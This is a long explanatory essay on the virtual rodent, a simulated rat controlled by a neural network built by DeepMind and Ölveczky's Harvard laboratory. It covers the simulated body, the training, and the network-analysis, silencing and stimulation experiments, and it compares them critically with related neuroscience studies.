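# Greg Wayne and the Virtual Rodent Built by DeepMind and Ölveczky's Laboratory

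## The study, its authors and how the simulated rat was built

The virtual rodent is a simulated rat controlled by an artificial neural network. Six researchers at the AI company DeepMind in London and at Harvard University built it to study how a nervous system might control a body. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) describes how they trained the network on four tasks, recorded its activity while the rat moved, and then interfered with that activity, much as a neuroscientist would with an animal. Neuroethology is the study of how nervous systems produce animals' natural behaviour, and "deep" refers to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

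The paper's guiding question is "Can a neuroscientist understand a virtual rodent?" The wording plays on a 2002 satirical essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio, and on a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor. The 2020 network (named here for the year of its conference publication) learned by trial and error, without imitating real rats. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a later version to imitate real rats, which made direct comparison with rat brains possible.

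### Why study an artificial animal

Researchers studying a living rat record only a small sample of its neurons, have to estimate much of what the animal sees and feels, and can only guess at what shaped the circuit they are recording. With the virtual rodent, Merel and colleagues could log every sensory input, every movement and the activity of every unit (one artificial element of the network). They also knew how the units connect, where the variability comes from, and what objective they had trained each part to meet.

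Knowing the training objective matters most for the group's argument. If an analysis of the recordings suggested that one part of the network tracks expected reward while another produces movement, the group could check that against its own training set-up, which nobody can do with a real rat. It judged its analyses partly by whether they recovered the objectives without assuming them. Knowing the objective shows what a part of the network learned to do, but not how it does it.

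Motor neuroscientists usually confine an animal to one restricted behaviour in their experiments, so their theories of how brains produce movement have developed around single tasks. It is unclear how far those theories extend to an animal that runs, climbs and forages. With a single network that does several of these things in one body, researchers can test the theories more broadly.

The paper calls the rodent a "platform" rather than a model organism, the biologist's term for a species studied because the findings should hold for other species. Still, it is fair to read part of the argument as treating the rodent like a model organism, since the group hopes to gain insight "by proxy" into real rats. A system with a known answer can be used to test a method of analysis without being very rat-like, although the method still has to carry over to brains. Learning about rats by proxy requires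 the network and the rat to solve the problem of movement in similar ways, and building the network does not establish that.

### The authors and Greg Wayne's part

Josh Merel, Diego Aldarondo and Jesse Marshall share first authorship. According to the paper's contribution statement, all six authors conceived the project. Merel and Yuval Tassa built the simulated body from measurements that Aldarondo and Marshall collected, and Merel trained the network. Marshall analysed the behaviour and what the network's activity represented, while Aldarondo analysed how that activity changed over time. The three first authors drafted the text. The statement lists no separate task for Greg Wayne of DeepMind or Bence Ölveczky of Harvard.

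Some elements of the rodent study came from Wayne's earlier work. He was last author on *Hierarchical visuomotor control of humanoids* (Merel, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018), which trained simulated humans on versions of two of the rodent's tasks, running over gaps and foraging in a maze. The humanoid had 56 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, such as bending an elbow. The group first trained small networks to reproduce short clips of recorded human movement. A second network, with memory and a camera, then chose which fragments of those clips to play, each about a tenth of a second long. When the researchers left out the recorded movements and trained a single network from scratch, it failed completely at foraging.

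The rodent network did learn to forage from scratch. The researchers do not explain the difference. The rodent's low, four-legged body probably helped, because it is harder to tip over than a humanoid and has fewer degrees of freedom to coordinate, but the training algorithm had also changed.

Wayne also wrote a review with Merel and the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, published the same winter as the rodent paper. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (2019) argues that engineers who want one controller to produce many behaviours keep arriving at similar layered designs, and that these designs help explain the layered anatomy of the mammalian nervous system. Wayne had earlier worked with Marblestone and with Kording, who also co-wrote the microprocessor study. Their 2016 paper, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain learns by optimizing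 cost functions (measures of how badly a system performs a task) and that different brain areas optimize different ones.

Wayne seems to have made no public statement about the virtual rodent, though he has spoken publicly about related subjects. He was a guest on DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), in an episode on AI and neuroscience released before the rodent paper. He later discussed an AI assistant in an interview presented in Google's *Listen to our podcast conversation about Project Astra*.

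### The body

The measurements came from female Long-Evans rats, a common laboratory strain. Aldarondo and Marshall weighed the limb segments and organs of two cadavers, whose total masses were 281 and 301 grams. They measured lengths with calipers over the skin of anaesthetised rats, and confirmed on a dissected rat that skin measurements were close to the lengths of the bones. The paper reports length measurements from seven rats, but its table lists one animal number twice, once for measurements over skin and once over bone, so there may have been six. Lengths varied a good deal between animals, with the left shinbone ranging from about 34 to 50 millimetres.

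Merel and Tassa designed the body around a commercial 3D model of a rodent skeleton, which they used only as a reference. The parts that move and collide are linked body segments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies respond to forces and contacts. Tassa and two co-authors had introduced MuJoCo in a 2012 paper. The skin that appears in the videos is cosmetic. When Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2020) published the study under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations, they announced that they would release the rodent as part of DeepMind's open collection of simulated bodies and tasks.

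The network controls 38 degrees of freedom through simulated actuators, which supply the forces in place of muscles. The tail, spine and neck each have several joints, and tendons move groups of these together, so the network can bend the back without a separate command for every joint. In their review, Merel and colleagues list this coupling, which they call multi-joint coordination, among the features that make a complicated body easier to control. The simulated rat's anatomy provides some of this coordination before any learning.

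Vision comes from a colour camera on the head with a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, coarser than a typical desktop icon. The rest of what the network receives is mostly proprioception, the sense of the position and motion of one's own body. It includes the following:

- the angles and angular velocities of the joints, and the positions and velocities of the tendons
- the positions of the head and paws relative to the pelvis
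- the velocity, rotation and acceleration of the pelvis
- a signal for which way is up, loosely comparable to the sense of balance from the inner ear

Sensors in the paws register touch. The simulation gives the rat no whiskers, hearing or smell.

### The four tasks

In the gaps task, the rat runs along a corridor and has to jump over breaks in the floor. It is rewarded for moving at a target speed, so it gets feedback more or less continuously. The bowl task also gives steady feedback. The rat starts in a bowl-shaped region of hilly ground, and its reward grows in proportion to its distance from the centre.

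The maze task gives rewards less often. The rat has to collect all the blue orbs in the maze, and it gets a reward only when it reaches one. Researchers call such rewards sparse, because an untrained network may go a long time without any sign that it is doing better or worse.

The two-tap task tests timing. In an open field, the rat approaches an orb, touches it with a forepaw, and must touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100. Each correct touch earns a reward, and a second touch outside that window leads to a time-out. The paper cites a 2015 experiment from Ölveczky's laboratory, on the role of motor cortex in a learned skill in rats, as one source for its tasks. Of those tasks, two-tap most resembles a laboratory test of motor skill.

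One network has to do all four tasks, and no label or cue names the current one, so the network has to identify it from the camera image. This matters for the later analyses because any distinction the network makes between tasks must have developed from sensory input during training.

### One time step through the network

At each step the simulator provides a camera image and a set of proprioceptive (body) readings. Two small networks, called encoders, convert these into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the useful information. The image encoder is a residual network, a common type of image-processing network in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers. The encoder for the proprioceptive readings is a simpler network with a few layers.

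The features then enter the core. The core is recurrent: part of what it calculates at one step remains available at the next, which gives it a memory. It is built from long short-term memory units, or LSTMs, a design from 1997. Each unit holds a running value, its cell state, which it updates at every step by a rule of this form:

new cell state = (keep × old cell state) + (write × new content)

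"Keep" and "write" are numbers between 0 and 1 that the unit calculates from its current input and the network's recent output. The unit retains its stored value when keep is near 1 and write is near 0, and replaces it when the settings are reversed. The two-tap task requires some memory because the paw sensors no longer register contact half a second after the first touch, but the network still has to time the second touch. The group recorded the cell states when it analysed the network's activity.

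The core's output goes to the policy layers, a stack of one to three further LSTM layers. Each layer has 128 units in the two-tap recordings the group shows. The policy layers also receive proprioceptive readings and encoded features through shortcut paths. Unlike the humanoid controller, the design therefore does not strictly separate a high level that receives vision from a low level that receives only proprioception.

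The last policy layer produces probabilities over possible movements, and the network draws its commands from them at random, which lets it try variations during training. The simulator applies the resulting forces, calculates where the body ends up, and returns a new image, new body readings and any reward before the cycle repeats.

### How the network learned

The training method is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The quantity that counts is the return, the total reward from now on, with later rewards usually discounted:

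*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 (Merel and colleagues used 0.99 for most of the humanoid tasks). The difficulty is working out which of thousands of small movements contributed to a reward. If the rat reaches an orb, its last turn may have helped, or it may have been going to get there anyway.

Actor-critic methods deal with this by training two things together. The critic learns a value function *V*, a prediction of the return from the present situation. The actor, also called the policy, selects the movements. After the fact, the learner can compare what happened with what the critic predicted:

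*A*ₜ = *G*ₜ − *V*ₜ

This difference is called the advantage. If it is positive, things went better than expected after that action, and training makes the action more likely in similar situations. If the rat was going to reach the orb anyway, the critic will have predicted a high return, so the turn gets little extra credit. In the virtual rodent, the core learns through the critic's prediction task, and the policy layers are the actor.

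Many copies of the simulation ran in parallel and stored their experience, and a central learner sampled from this store to update the network. The network had usually changed a little since the stored actions were taken, so the critic's update corrected for the mismatch with a method called V-trace. The group updated the actor with a variant of maximum a posteriori policy optimization. Roughly, this algorithm gives more weight to past actions with larger advantages, then shifts the policy towards those actions.

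Both updates rely on backpropagation, the standard way of finding out how each connection in a network contributed to an error. It starts at the output and calculates each layer's contribution from that of the layer after it. Marblestone and colleagues describe a cruder alternative, which is to "twiddle" one connection at a time and see whether the result improves, but this is far too slow in a large network.

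In the virtual rodent, this backward calculation stops where the policy layers meet the core. The policy layers still receive the core's output and learn to use it, but corrections for actions that turn out badly do not change the core, which learns only from errors in predicting reward.

Merel and colleagues report the block but do not explain it. Their review's discussion of modular objectives offers a likely reason. They argue that parts of a control system can benefit from separate training goals, because a part may then learn from a signal that is richer or better understood than success at the whole task. Their main example is a network whose internal representations learn to predict future sensory data while the controller learns from reward. The rodent's core fits this example loosely, since it predicts reward rather than sensation. Marblestone and colleagues similarly propose that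 different areas of the brain have different objectives.

Whatever the motive, the block makes the network easier to interpret. If the actor's corrections had reached the core, the core's activity would have reflected two objectives. Because they didn't, the core never learned to produce movement, and any information about movement in it either came in with the senses or helped to predict reward. But the block also means that some of the division of labour between the core and the policy layers was designed in. Finding that division is therefore good evidence that an analysis works, but much weaker evidence that motor systems in general divide up in this way.

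The bowl task was harder to learn than the other three when all four were mixed together in training, though the group did not explain why. The group therefore first trained a separate expert network on the bowl task alone. Then, while the main network was learning all four tasks, a method called kickstarting added a small penalty on the bowl task for choosing actions unlike the expert's. The penalty's weight was only 0.001 or 0.005, so the main network still had to learn from reward.

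This made training more reliable across seeds, which are repeated runs that start from different random connection strengths. The group wanted reliable training because it planned to compare designs with one, two or three policy layers, with or without skip connections that let signals bypass a layer. If some of those networks had never learned to leave the bowl, any difference in their activity might have reflected that failure. The group then recorded 25 trials per task from each design, logging the rat's movements, the forces, the sensory inputs and the cell states of the core and policy layers.

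## What the network's activity showed while the simulated rat moved

Merel and colleagues had to describe the rat's behaviour before they could investigate what the network's activity corresponded to. They worked from the 25 logged trials per task for each network design. The behaviour looks different at different timescales. Within a twentieth of a second, it is only joints turning under various forces. Over a second or two, it is a recognisable jump or turn, and over longer stretches it is a search for orbs.

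### Mapping the behaviour

The group first used principal components analysis (PCA) to reduce the rat's posture to 30 numbers, 15 from its joint angles and 15 from its joint positions. PCA replaces many correlated measurements with the few combinations that vary most. The group then measured how strongly these numbers oscillated at different frequencies from moment to moment. It defined fast motion as 5 to 25 Hz (cycles of a fifth of a second or less) and slow motion as 0.3 to 5 Hz (cycles of up to about three seconds).

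To check that these measures picked out real behaviours, the group placed every moment on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together. Running, jumping, rearing, climbing and spinning fell in different regions, which the researchers labelled by hand. The virtual rodent was trained without recorded rat movements, and the details of its movements did not match those of real rats, but it galloped at 4 to 5 Hz, as laboratory rats do.

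Joint speeds and forces covered a similar range in all four tasks, while low-frequency movement differed more between tasks. The group concluded that the network adapts similar movements to different tasks. Some of the overlap would be hard to avoid, since the same actuators move the same body in every task. The low-frequency movement also doesn't reflect strategy alone, because it includes the rhythm of the gallop.

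### How to compare activity with behaviour

There is no obvious way to match 128 units to 30 measures of posture one by one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem by asking whether the same pairs of behaviours look alike in both sets of numbers. If running and jumping involve similar postures and also produce similar activity, then posture and activity agree about that pair. The group applied the method as follows:

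1. Sort all the recorded moments into 50 clusters of similar behaviour. The group did this separately for eight sets of features, including joint angles, forces, posture and motion at different speeds.
2. Average each unit's activity over the moments in each cluster. This gives a table *X* with one row per cluster and one column per unit.
3. Average the behavioural features in the same way, to give a table *Y*. To compare two layers of the network, let *Y* hold the second layer's activity instead.
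4. Centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean.
5. Calculate how well the similarities between the rows of *X* agree with those between the rows of *Y*.

For the last step the group used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

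Suppose there are only three behaviours, one unit and one feature. Relative to its mean, the unit's activity is 1 during running, −1 during rearing and 0 during spinning, so *X* = (1, −1, 0). The feature is *Y* = (1, 0, −1). Then *Y*ᵀ*X* = 1, while *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* are both 2, so the score is 1²/(2 × 2) = 1/4. Comparing *X* with itself gives 2²/(2 × 2) = 1. With single columns like these, CKA is just the square of the ordinary correlation, which here is 1/2. (The 2019 preprint prints the formula without the square, so that *X* would score only 1/2 against itself. This looks like a misprint, since the next line describes the correct quantity.)

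### What the core and policy layers represented

Activity in the core, which the group trained only to predict reward, typically rose and fell over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the policy layers, which produce the movements, changed within a second. RSA also showed that the policy layers matched fast motion better than the core did. The core's match was more moderate, and closer for slow motion than for fast. In networks with three policy layers, the first layer matched slow features more strongly and the last layer matched fast ones.

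Activity throughout the network resembled behaviours and postures more than forces, even in the last policy layer, whose output sets the forces. Merel and colleagues suggest that representing behaviours helps a network produce movement from moment to moment, an idea that neuroscientists had already proposed for brains.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the scores support. Information about the forces must be present in the last policy layer, which produces the commands. A low CKA shows only that forces do not account for the main pattern in the activity. Also, the group analysed the LSTM cell states, but an LSTM layer passes on only a filtered version of them. The policy layers receive body readings through a shortcut, so part of the match with posture may reflect the input.

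The group next tested whether a layer represents the same behaviour in the same way in different tasks. It compared each layer's activity across pairs of tasks, using only the clusters of behaviour that occurred in both. The last policy layer had similar patterns in the maze and two-tap tasks, and in the gaps and maze tasks. The core's patterns differed between tasks for almost every kind of behaviour. Networks with a single policy layer had the most similar patterns across tasks, which the group attributes to smaller networks having to reuse more. But adding a layer makes a network both deeper and larger, so the comparison does not show which matters.

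The separate training goals probably explain much of the difference between the core and the policy layers. Expected reward usually changes gradually and depends on the task. Joint commands must change several times within a stride, and a stride is much the same in a maze as in a corridor. The paper does not report running the same analysis on an untrained network with identical wiring, which would have shown how much of the difference came from learning.

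### Sequences between the two taps

RSA averages over time, so it cannot show how activity develops during a movement. To study this, the group used the two-tap task. It averaged each unit's activity over many performances and ordered the 128 units in each layer by when they peaked. The plots show a diagonal band, with some units peaking at every stage between the first tap and the second. A network could use such a sequence to time the 800-millisecond wait. Neuroscientists have recorded similar sequences in rats and songbirds during learned behaviour.

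Sorting traces by peak time can produce a diagonal even from pure noise, because every trace has a highest point somewhere and the sorting lines those points up. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* (2024) notes that sorting may define sequences even in random data, and shows that its own sequences disappear when the recordings are shuffled. In *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* (2016), a rat study that the virtual rodent paper cites, Akhlaghpour, Wiskerke and colleagues shifted each neuron's activity by a random amount of time and found that the sorted result looked quite different. As another check, *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025) sorts the neurons using odd-numbered trials and then plots the even-numbered ones.

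Merel and colleagues did something close to this last check for running. They ordered the units of the final policy layer by their peak times in one task, then applied that order to running in the other tasks, over 200 milliseconds of the stride. The units still peaked in largely the same sequence, which would not happen if the order were due to chance. They show no equivalent test for the two-tap sequence, although they report that it repeated reliably. Even a real sequence there would not establish that the units track elapsed time, because the rat keeps moving between the taps, and units that follow its posture would also peak one after another.

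Across trials, activity also varied less between the taps than just before or after them. The units add no noise, so the variation comes from the randomly drawn movements and reaches the units through the senses. The drop suggests that the rat moved more consistently when timing mattered. Neuroscientists often see variability fall when a stimulus appears or a task begins, and the group proposes that a need for precision may be part of the reason in brains too.

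### Rotations, and what they mean

The activity of 128 units at one moment is a list of 128 numbers, or a point in a space with 128 dimensions. As the rat moves, the point traces a path. Neuroscientists call the pattern rotational dynamics when the path circles in a plane. Mark Churchland and colleagues popularized the idea in a 2012 study of motor cortex in monkeys making reaching movements, and the study also introduced a method called jPCA.

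The method first uses PCA to reduce the activity to six dimensions. It then fits a rule for how the point *x* moves:

d*x*/d*t* = *Mx*, with *M*ᵀ = −*M*

The condition on the matrix *M* forces the velocity to be at right angles to *x*, so the point can go around the centre but never towards or away from it. In two dimensions the rule becomes

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*ωx*₂ and d*x*₂/d*t* = *ωx*₁

One solution, *x*₁ = cos *ωt* and *x*₂ = sin *ωt*, traces a circle *ω*/2π times per second. In six dimensions, the fit gives three planes, each with its own rotation speed.

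Merel and colleagues found slower rotations in the core's activity than in that of the policy layers. In the two-tap task, the core's fastest rotation occurred as the rat approached a reward, and its second fastest as the rat switched from running to tapping. The fastest rotation in the policy layers tracked the running stride, and the next fastest tracked the tapping sequence. The group interprets this to mean that the core turns sensory information into a signal about the task, which steers the policy layers towards one movement or another.

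jPCA will return rotations from any data, however, because the fit allows nothing else. What matters is how well they describe the activity, and whether they do so better than in artificial data with similar simple properties. The paper gives the share of the variance in each plane, but activity can vary a great deal in a plane without circling there, and the paper reports no test against artificial data. The group did see circling in the principal components before it applied jPCA. But PCA has a related weakness. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe work by M. Shinn showing that PCA produces oscillations from smooth signals that are merely shifted in time.

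A month after the rodent preprint appeared, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) made a similar case against jPCA in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*. They simulated 218 neurons peaking one after another, each with a single bump of activity of random height. Because jPCA normally subtracts the average response across conditions, they had to vary when the sequence began between conditions. jPCA then returned circles, which vanished when all the neurons peaked together. The researchers also used ordinary linear regression to transform Churchland's monkey recordings into a figure of eight, a shape nobody would call a mechanism of movement.

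Defenders of rotational dynamics have replied with stricter tests. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) reports that one elaborate shuffling method confirmed that the structure in such recordings is more than a by-product of simpler features. Kuzmina and colleagues still concluded from their own analysis of several datasets that rotations and travelling waves of activity are usually the same phenomenon. The virtual rodent's sequences and rotations are therefore probably one finding rather than two, as Merel and colleagues suggest when they call the rotations "likely a signature" of the sequences.

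Researchers also disagree about where rotations come from. Many had taken them as evidence that motor cortex generates movement patterns through its own internal connections. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, tested this with a network that controlled a simulated arm and received feedback from it. They pushed the arm off target and recorded the network's activity as it brought the arm back. They also analysed recordings from monkeys in a similar task. The table shows how well a pure rotation fits each signal, where 1 is a perfect fit.

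| Signal after a push to the arm | Fit (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 |
| Simulated joint angles and velocities | 0.39 |
| Simulated muscle activity | 0.02 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.41 |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 |

Artificial data with the same covariances as the first network's activity had a median fit of only 0.27, so smoothness and correlation alone did not explain that network's rotations. But removing the recurrent connections only weakened the rotations and did not eliminate them. In a commentary on the study, *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, Sani and Shanechi (2021) conclude that rotations in motor cortex may rely on feedback from the moving limb.

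When the virtual rodent's leg swings back and forth, its joint angle and angular velocity are about a quarter of a cycle apart, like the cosine and sine above. The network receives both, so its input already traces a loop with every stride. A rotation in the policy layers that follows the stride could come largely from that input.

More recent work gives stronger evidence that rotations do something useful. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network to control a robot arm with artificial muscles. The rotations in the network's activity fitted better than those in artificial data, and they were much weaker in networks without recurrent connections. When the researchers drove the arm with only the strongest rotating component, the arm moved at nearly a right angle to the direction of the reach,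 which suggested to them that rotations help to correct its course. Cutting the output connections of the units responsible for the rotation increased errors more than cutting connections at random.

Chen and colleagues also argue that rotations do not result from delays in sensory feedback. Even if they are right, feedback itself could still be a source, because Kalidindi and colleagues found rotations with the delay set to zero. The two studies are compatible if feedback can produce rotations and recurrent connections strengthen them. Neither study shows whether feedback or recurrent connections contributed more in the virtual rodent.

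### Similar methods applied to foraging agents

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues also studied behaviour and network activity together, in simulated foragers. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find food that runs out locally, drink, sleep and escape predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The agent has no limbs to coordinate, so the study does not address motor control, but it does test what this kind of analysis can reveal.

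The group trained networks with 512 recurrent units for 3 billion time steps. In a new arena, the trained agents explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. A statistical model of these choices showed that the agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, the food animals in this world, and avoided patches where they had met more predators. Agents without recurrent connections performed much worse, and one got stuck in small loops.

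To find out what the recurrent units represented, the researchers used a linear decoder, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of the units' activity. They fitted it on the first 75 per cent of each episode and tested it on the rest. It estimated the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance for times up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see this as evidence of memory and planning. The evidence for planning is weaker, because an agent that moves one square at a time cannot get far in a few steps, and its current heading also helps predict where it will be.

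The decoding also depended on training the network to predict its own current position as well as to collect reward. When the researchers removed this extra goal, decoding fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas though not in small ones. The paper says that planning-like behaviour arose "purely through emergent dynamics", but the representation of position that the decoder found did not arise from reward alone. A corresponding experiment with the virtual rodent would let corrections from the policy layers reach the core, then test how much of the difference between the core and those layers remained.

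## What silencing and stimulating parts of the network showed

The recordings show which activity accompanies a movement, but not whether the activity produces it. A policy unit that follows the stride may be driving the legs or only responding to the joint readings that come back from them. To tell these apart, researchers change the activity and watch the behaviour. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* explains that a circuit is necessary for a behaviour if inhibiting it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it evokes the behaviour. Where circuits are redundant, one can be sufficient without being necessary.

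Merel and colleagues tried both kinds of interference in the two-tap task.

### Silencing units

For the silencing experiment, the group used two networks trained from different random starting points. Between them, they had two habitual ways of reaching the orb, rearing up and a spinning jump. The group ranked the units by how strongly their activity varied during these movements, then clamped subsets of them to their mean activity between the first and second taps.

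Clamping a unit to its mean disrupts the network less than setting it to zero, because later layers still receive their usual average input and lose only the changes over time. Neuroscientists make a related distinction between instructive and permissive circuits, as in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*. An instructive circuit supplies a specific signal for a behaviour, while a permissive one only has to be active for other circuits to work normally. Clamping at the mean should preserve most of a permissive contribution, so it is a reasonable test of whether the changing signal matters.

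When the group clamped 64 units in the last policy layer, probably half the layer, the rat could no longer perform the spinning jump. When the group clamped core units that varied with the jump, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. In both networks, silencing policy units disrupted movement more than silencing core units did, and at several levels of silencing it also reduced task success more.

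Much of this follows from the wiring. The last policy layer comes directly before the motor commands, so clamping so much of it was likely to disturb movement whatever the units represented. The shortcut paths also let the policy layers do much without the core. The paper reports no comparison with equal numbers of randomly chosen units from the same layer, so it is unclear whether the units that varied most with the jump mattered more than the others.

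The kind of error is more informative than its size. A rat that jumps normally but misses has a problem with aim, which is harder to explain by the core's distance from the output. The missed jumps suggest that the policy layers had learned to use the core's reward predictions, or the memory behind them, to direct movement.

Ölveczky's laboratory had already found reason to be cautious about such conclusions. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, report that briefly silencing motor cortex in rats, or a region called the nucleus interface in songbirds, severely degraded the animals' performance. Yet *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that animals with permanent damage to motor or sensory areas of the forebrain may be unaffected or recover within days. In one songbird experiment, the sudden silencing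 disrupted a downstream area, and the behaviour returned once that area had adjusted. Ölveczky told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the more precise such tools are, the more careful researchers have to be.

Something similar could have happened in the virtual rodent. Clamping a set of core units, even at their mean values, gives the policy layers a combination of inputs that they may never have received in training. The rodent could have missed orbs because of this mismatch, not because it lost information about the target. The group could have checked by recording the policy layers during the silencing. It could also have continued training with the core units clamped, which would have resembled an animal's recovery from a lesion. The paper describes only the effects on behaviour.

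### Writing recorded activity back into the network

In the stimulation experiment, the group calculated a layer's average activity at each moment while the rat performed a movement naturally. It then overwrote the layer's cell states with this sequence at another time. This is much harder in animals. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* calls it an emerging challenge to stimulate a population of neurons with patterns consistent with the circuit's natural activity.

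The group stimulated the network during the two-tap task and sometimes made the rat spin as it did when searching the maze. Stimulating layers closer to the motor output produced spins more reliably, and success depended on the rat's posture and what it was already doing. Stimulating the core rarely produced spins but occasionally made the rat dash, which reminded the group of how the rat searched for orbs in the maze when controlled by many of their networks.

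The paper does not explain why posture mattered, but the design of the LSTM units suggests one reason. Each unit passes on its cell state through a gate, which it sets according to its current input. Overwriting the cell state doesn't hold the gate constant, so the layer's output still depends on the body's posture at that moment. Physics also matters, since joint forces that spin a standing rat may do little to one stretched out in a run.

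The spins are fair evidence that activity in the later policy layers can be enough to start a whole movement, at least from a suitable posture. The dashes are weaker evidence about the core, because they were sporadic and the group doesn't compare them with how often the rat dashes without stimulation. Both experiments used a single task, and much of the detail comes from individual trials that the group chose as representative.

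### Can the methods recover a known answer?

The results of silencing and stimulating the network fit both the earlier recordings and the training goals of the core and the policy layers, so in this case the methods recovered a known answer. Jonas and Kording had run this kind of test on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), with discouraging results.

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring in enough detail for software to simulate all 3,510 of its main transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. In the lesion experiment, they fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

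| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

A neuroscientist who found this pattern in a brain might conclude that some of the 186 transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple components such as adders, and the ones that matter for one game would probably differ from those that matter for another.

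Their other analyses had similar problems. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five they show was directly connected with brightness. A technique similar in purpose to PCA found the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, but gave little insight into how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording say that understanding a part of a system means being able to describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part.

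Merel and colleagues answer that the methods' supposed failure on a chip is "partly a misdirection". They argue that neuroscientists developed these methods for real brains, often building in assumptions about how biological control systems are organised, so a poor result on a chip would not be very surprising. Jonas and Kording, who had anticipated this answer, agree that a brain is very different from a processor, but point out that it also has modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that may act as clocks. They see little reason to expect the methods to be more meaningful on brains.

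I think the rodent group has a point about RSA and jPCA, which look for patterns spread across many units.

A recurrent network has such patterns, whereas 44 per cent of the chip's transistors are each needed for every game. But the reply assumes that brains are more like the network than the chip in the ways that matter, and success on the network cannot establish that.

Recovering the roles of the core and the policy layers was also a fairly easy test, because the researchers knew which units belonged to which layer and analysed each layer separately. The test could still have failed. If clamping the core had abolished the jump, they would have had to doubt either their methods or their picture of the network. A harder test would be to give someone who did not know the design all the units mixed together and ask them to sort the units by function.

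Jonas and Kording accept that destroying something as large as the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they deny that this amounts to understanding. Assigning reward prediction to the core and movement to the policy layers is about as coarse. None of the analyses explains how the network times the 800 milliseconds between taps or turns an orb's position into a well-aimed jump. The methods found a broad division of labour in a network that somewhat resembles a brain, but they leave most of Jonas and Kording's challenge unanswered.

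Jonas and Kording also suggest that lesions would be easier to interpret if the chip performed the same operation at every step. Researchers could design similarly simple tasks for the virtual rodent. They could also repeat the silencing in the other three tasks to see whether the units needed for the spinning jump also matter for running.

### A controller modelled on spinal circuits

The 64 units silenced in the 2020 network do not correspond to any known group of cells in a rat, so nobody could repeat the experiment in an animal even if the network were fully understood. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that the mechanisms of generic networks, including those of the virtual rodent, are difficult to relate to circuits that biologists have identified, though they grant that such networks are easier to train and can learn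 complex behaviour.

Their alternative, Rat NCAP, controls Rat v2, a revised version of the same body that keeps the 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The group corrected the ranges of several joints, reshaped the limbs so that all four paws rest on the ground, and gave each paw two sensors that measure contact force. It also cut the tail from 28 segments to 6 to save computation.

The original actuators pulled each joint towards a target angle with fixed stiffness. Rat NCAP instead controls each joint through two opposed springs, which stand in for a flexor muscle and an extensor muscle:

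*τ* = *a*₁*k*₁(*q*₁ − *q*) + *a*₂*k*₂(*q*₂ − *q*)

Here *τ* is the turning force, *q* is the joint's current angle, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activations of the two muscles. Each muscle has its own stiffness *k* and pulls the joint towards its own angle, *q*₁ or *q*₂. Activating one muscle more than the other changes the joint's resting angle, while activating both more strongly makes the joint stiffer. The same neural circuit earned more reward with this arrangement than with three alternatives, and it earned the least with direct control of the turning forces.

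The controller works in four stages:

1. A brainstem signal between 0 and 1 represents the target speed.
2. A rhythm circuit generates the stepping pattern. Each limb has a flexor unit and an extensor unit that inhibit each other, and further units, modelled on known types of spinal neuron, coordinate the limbs.
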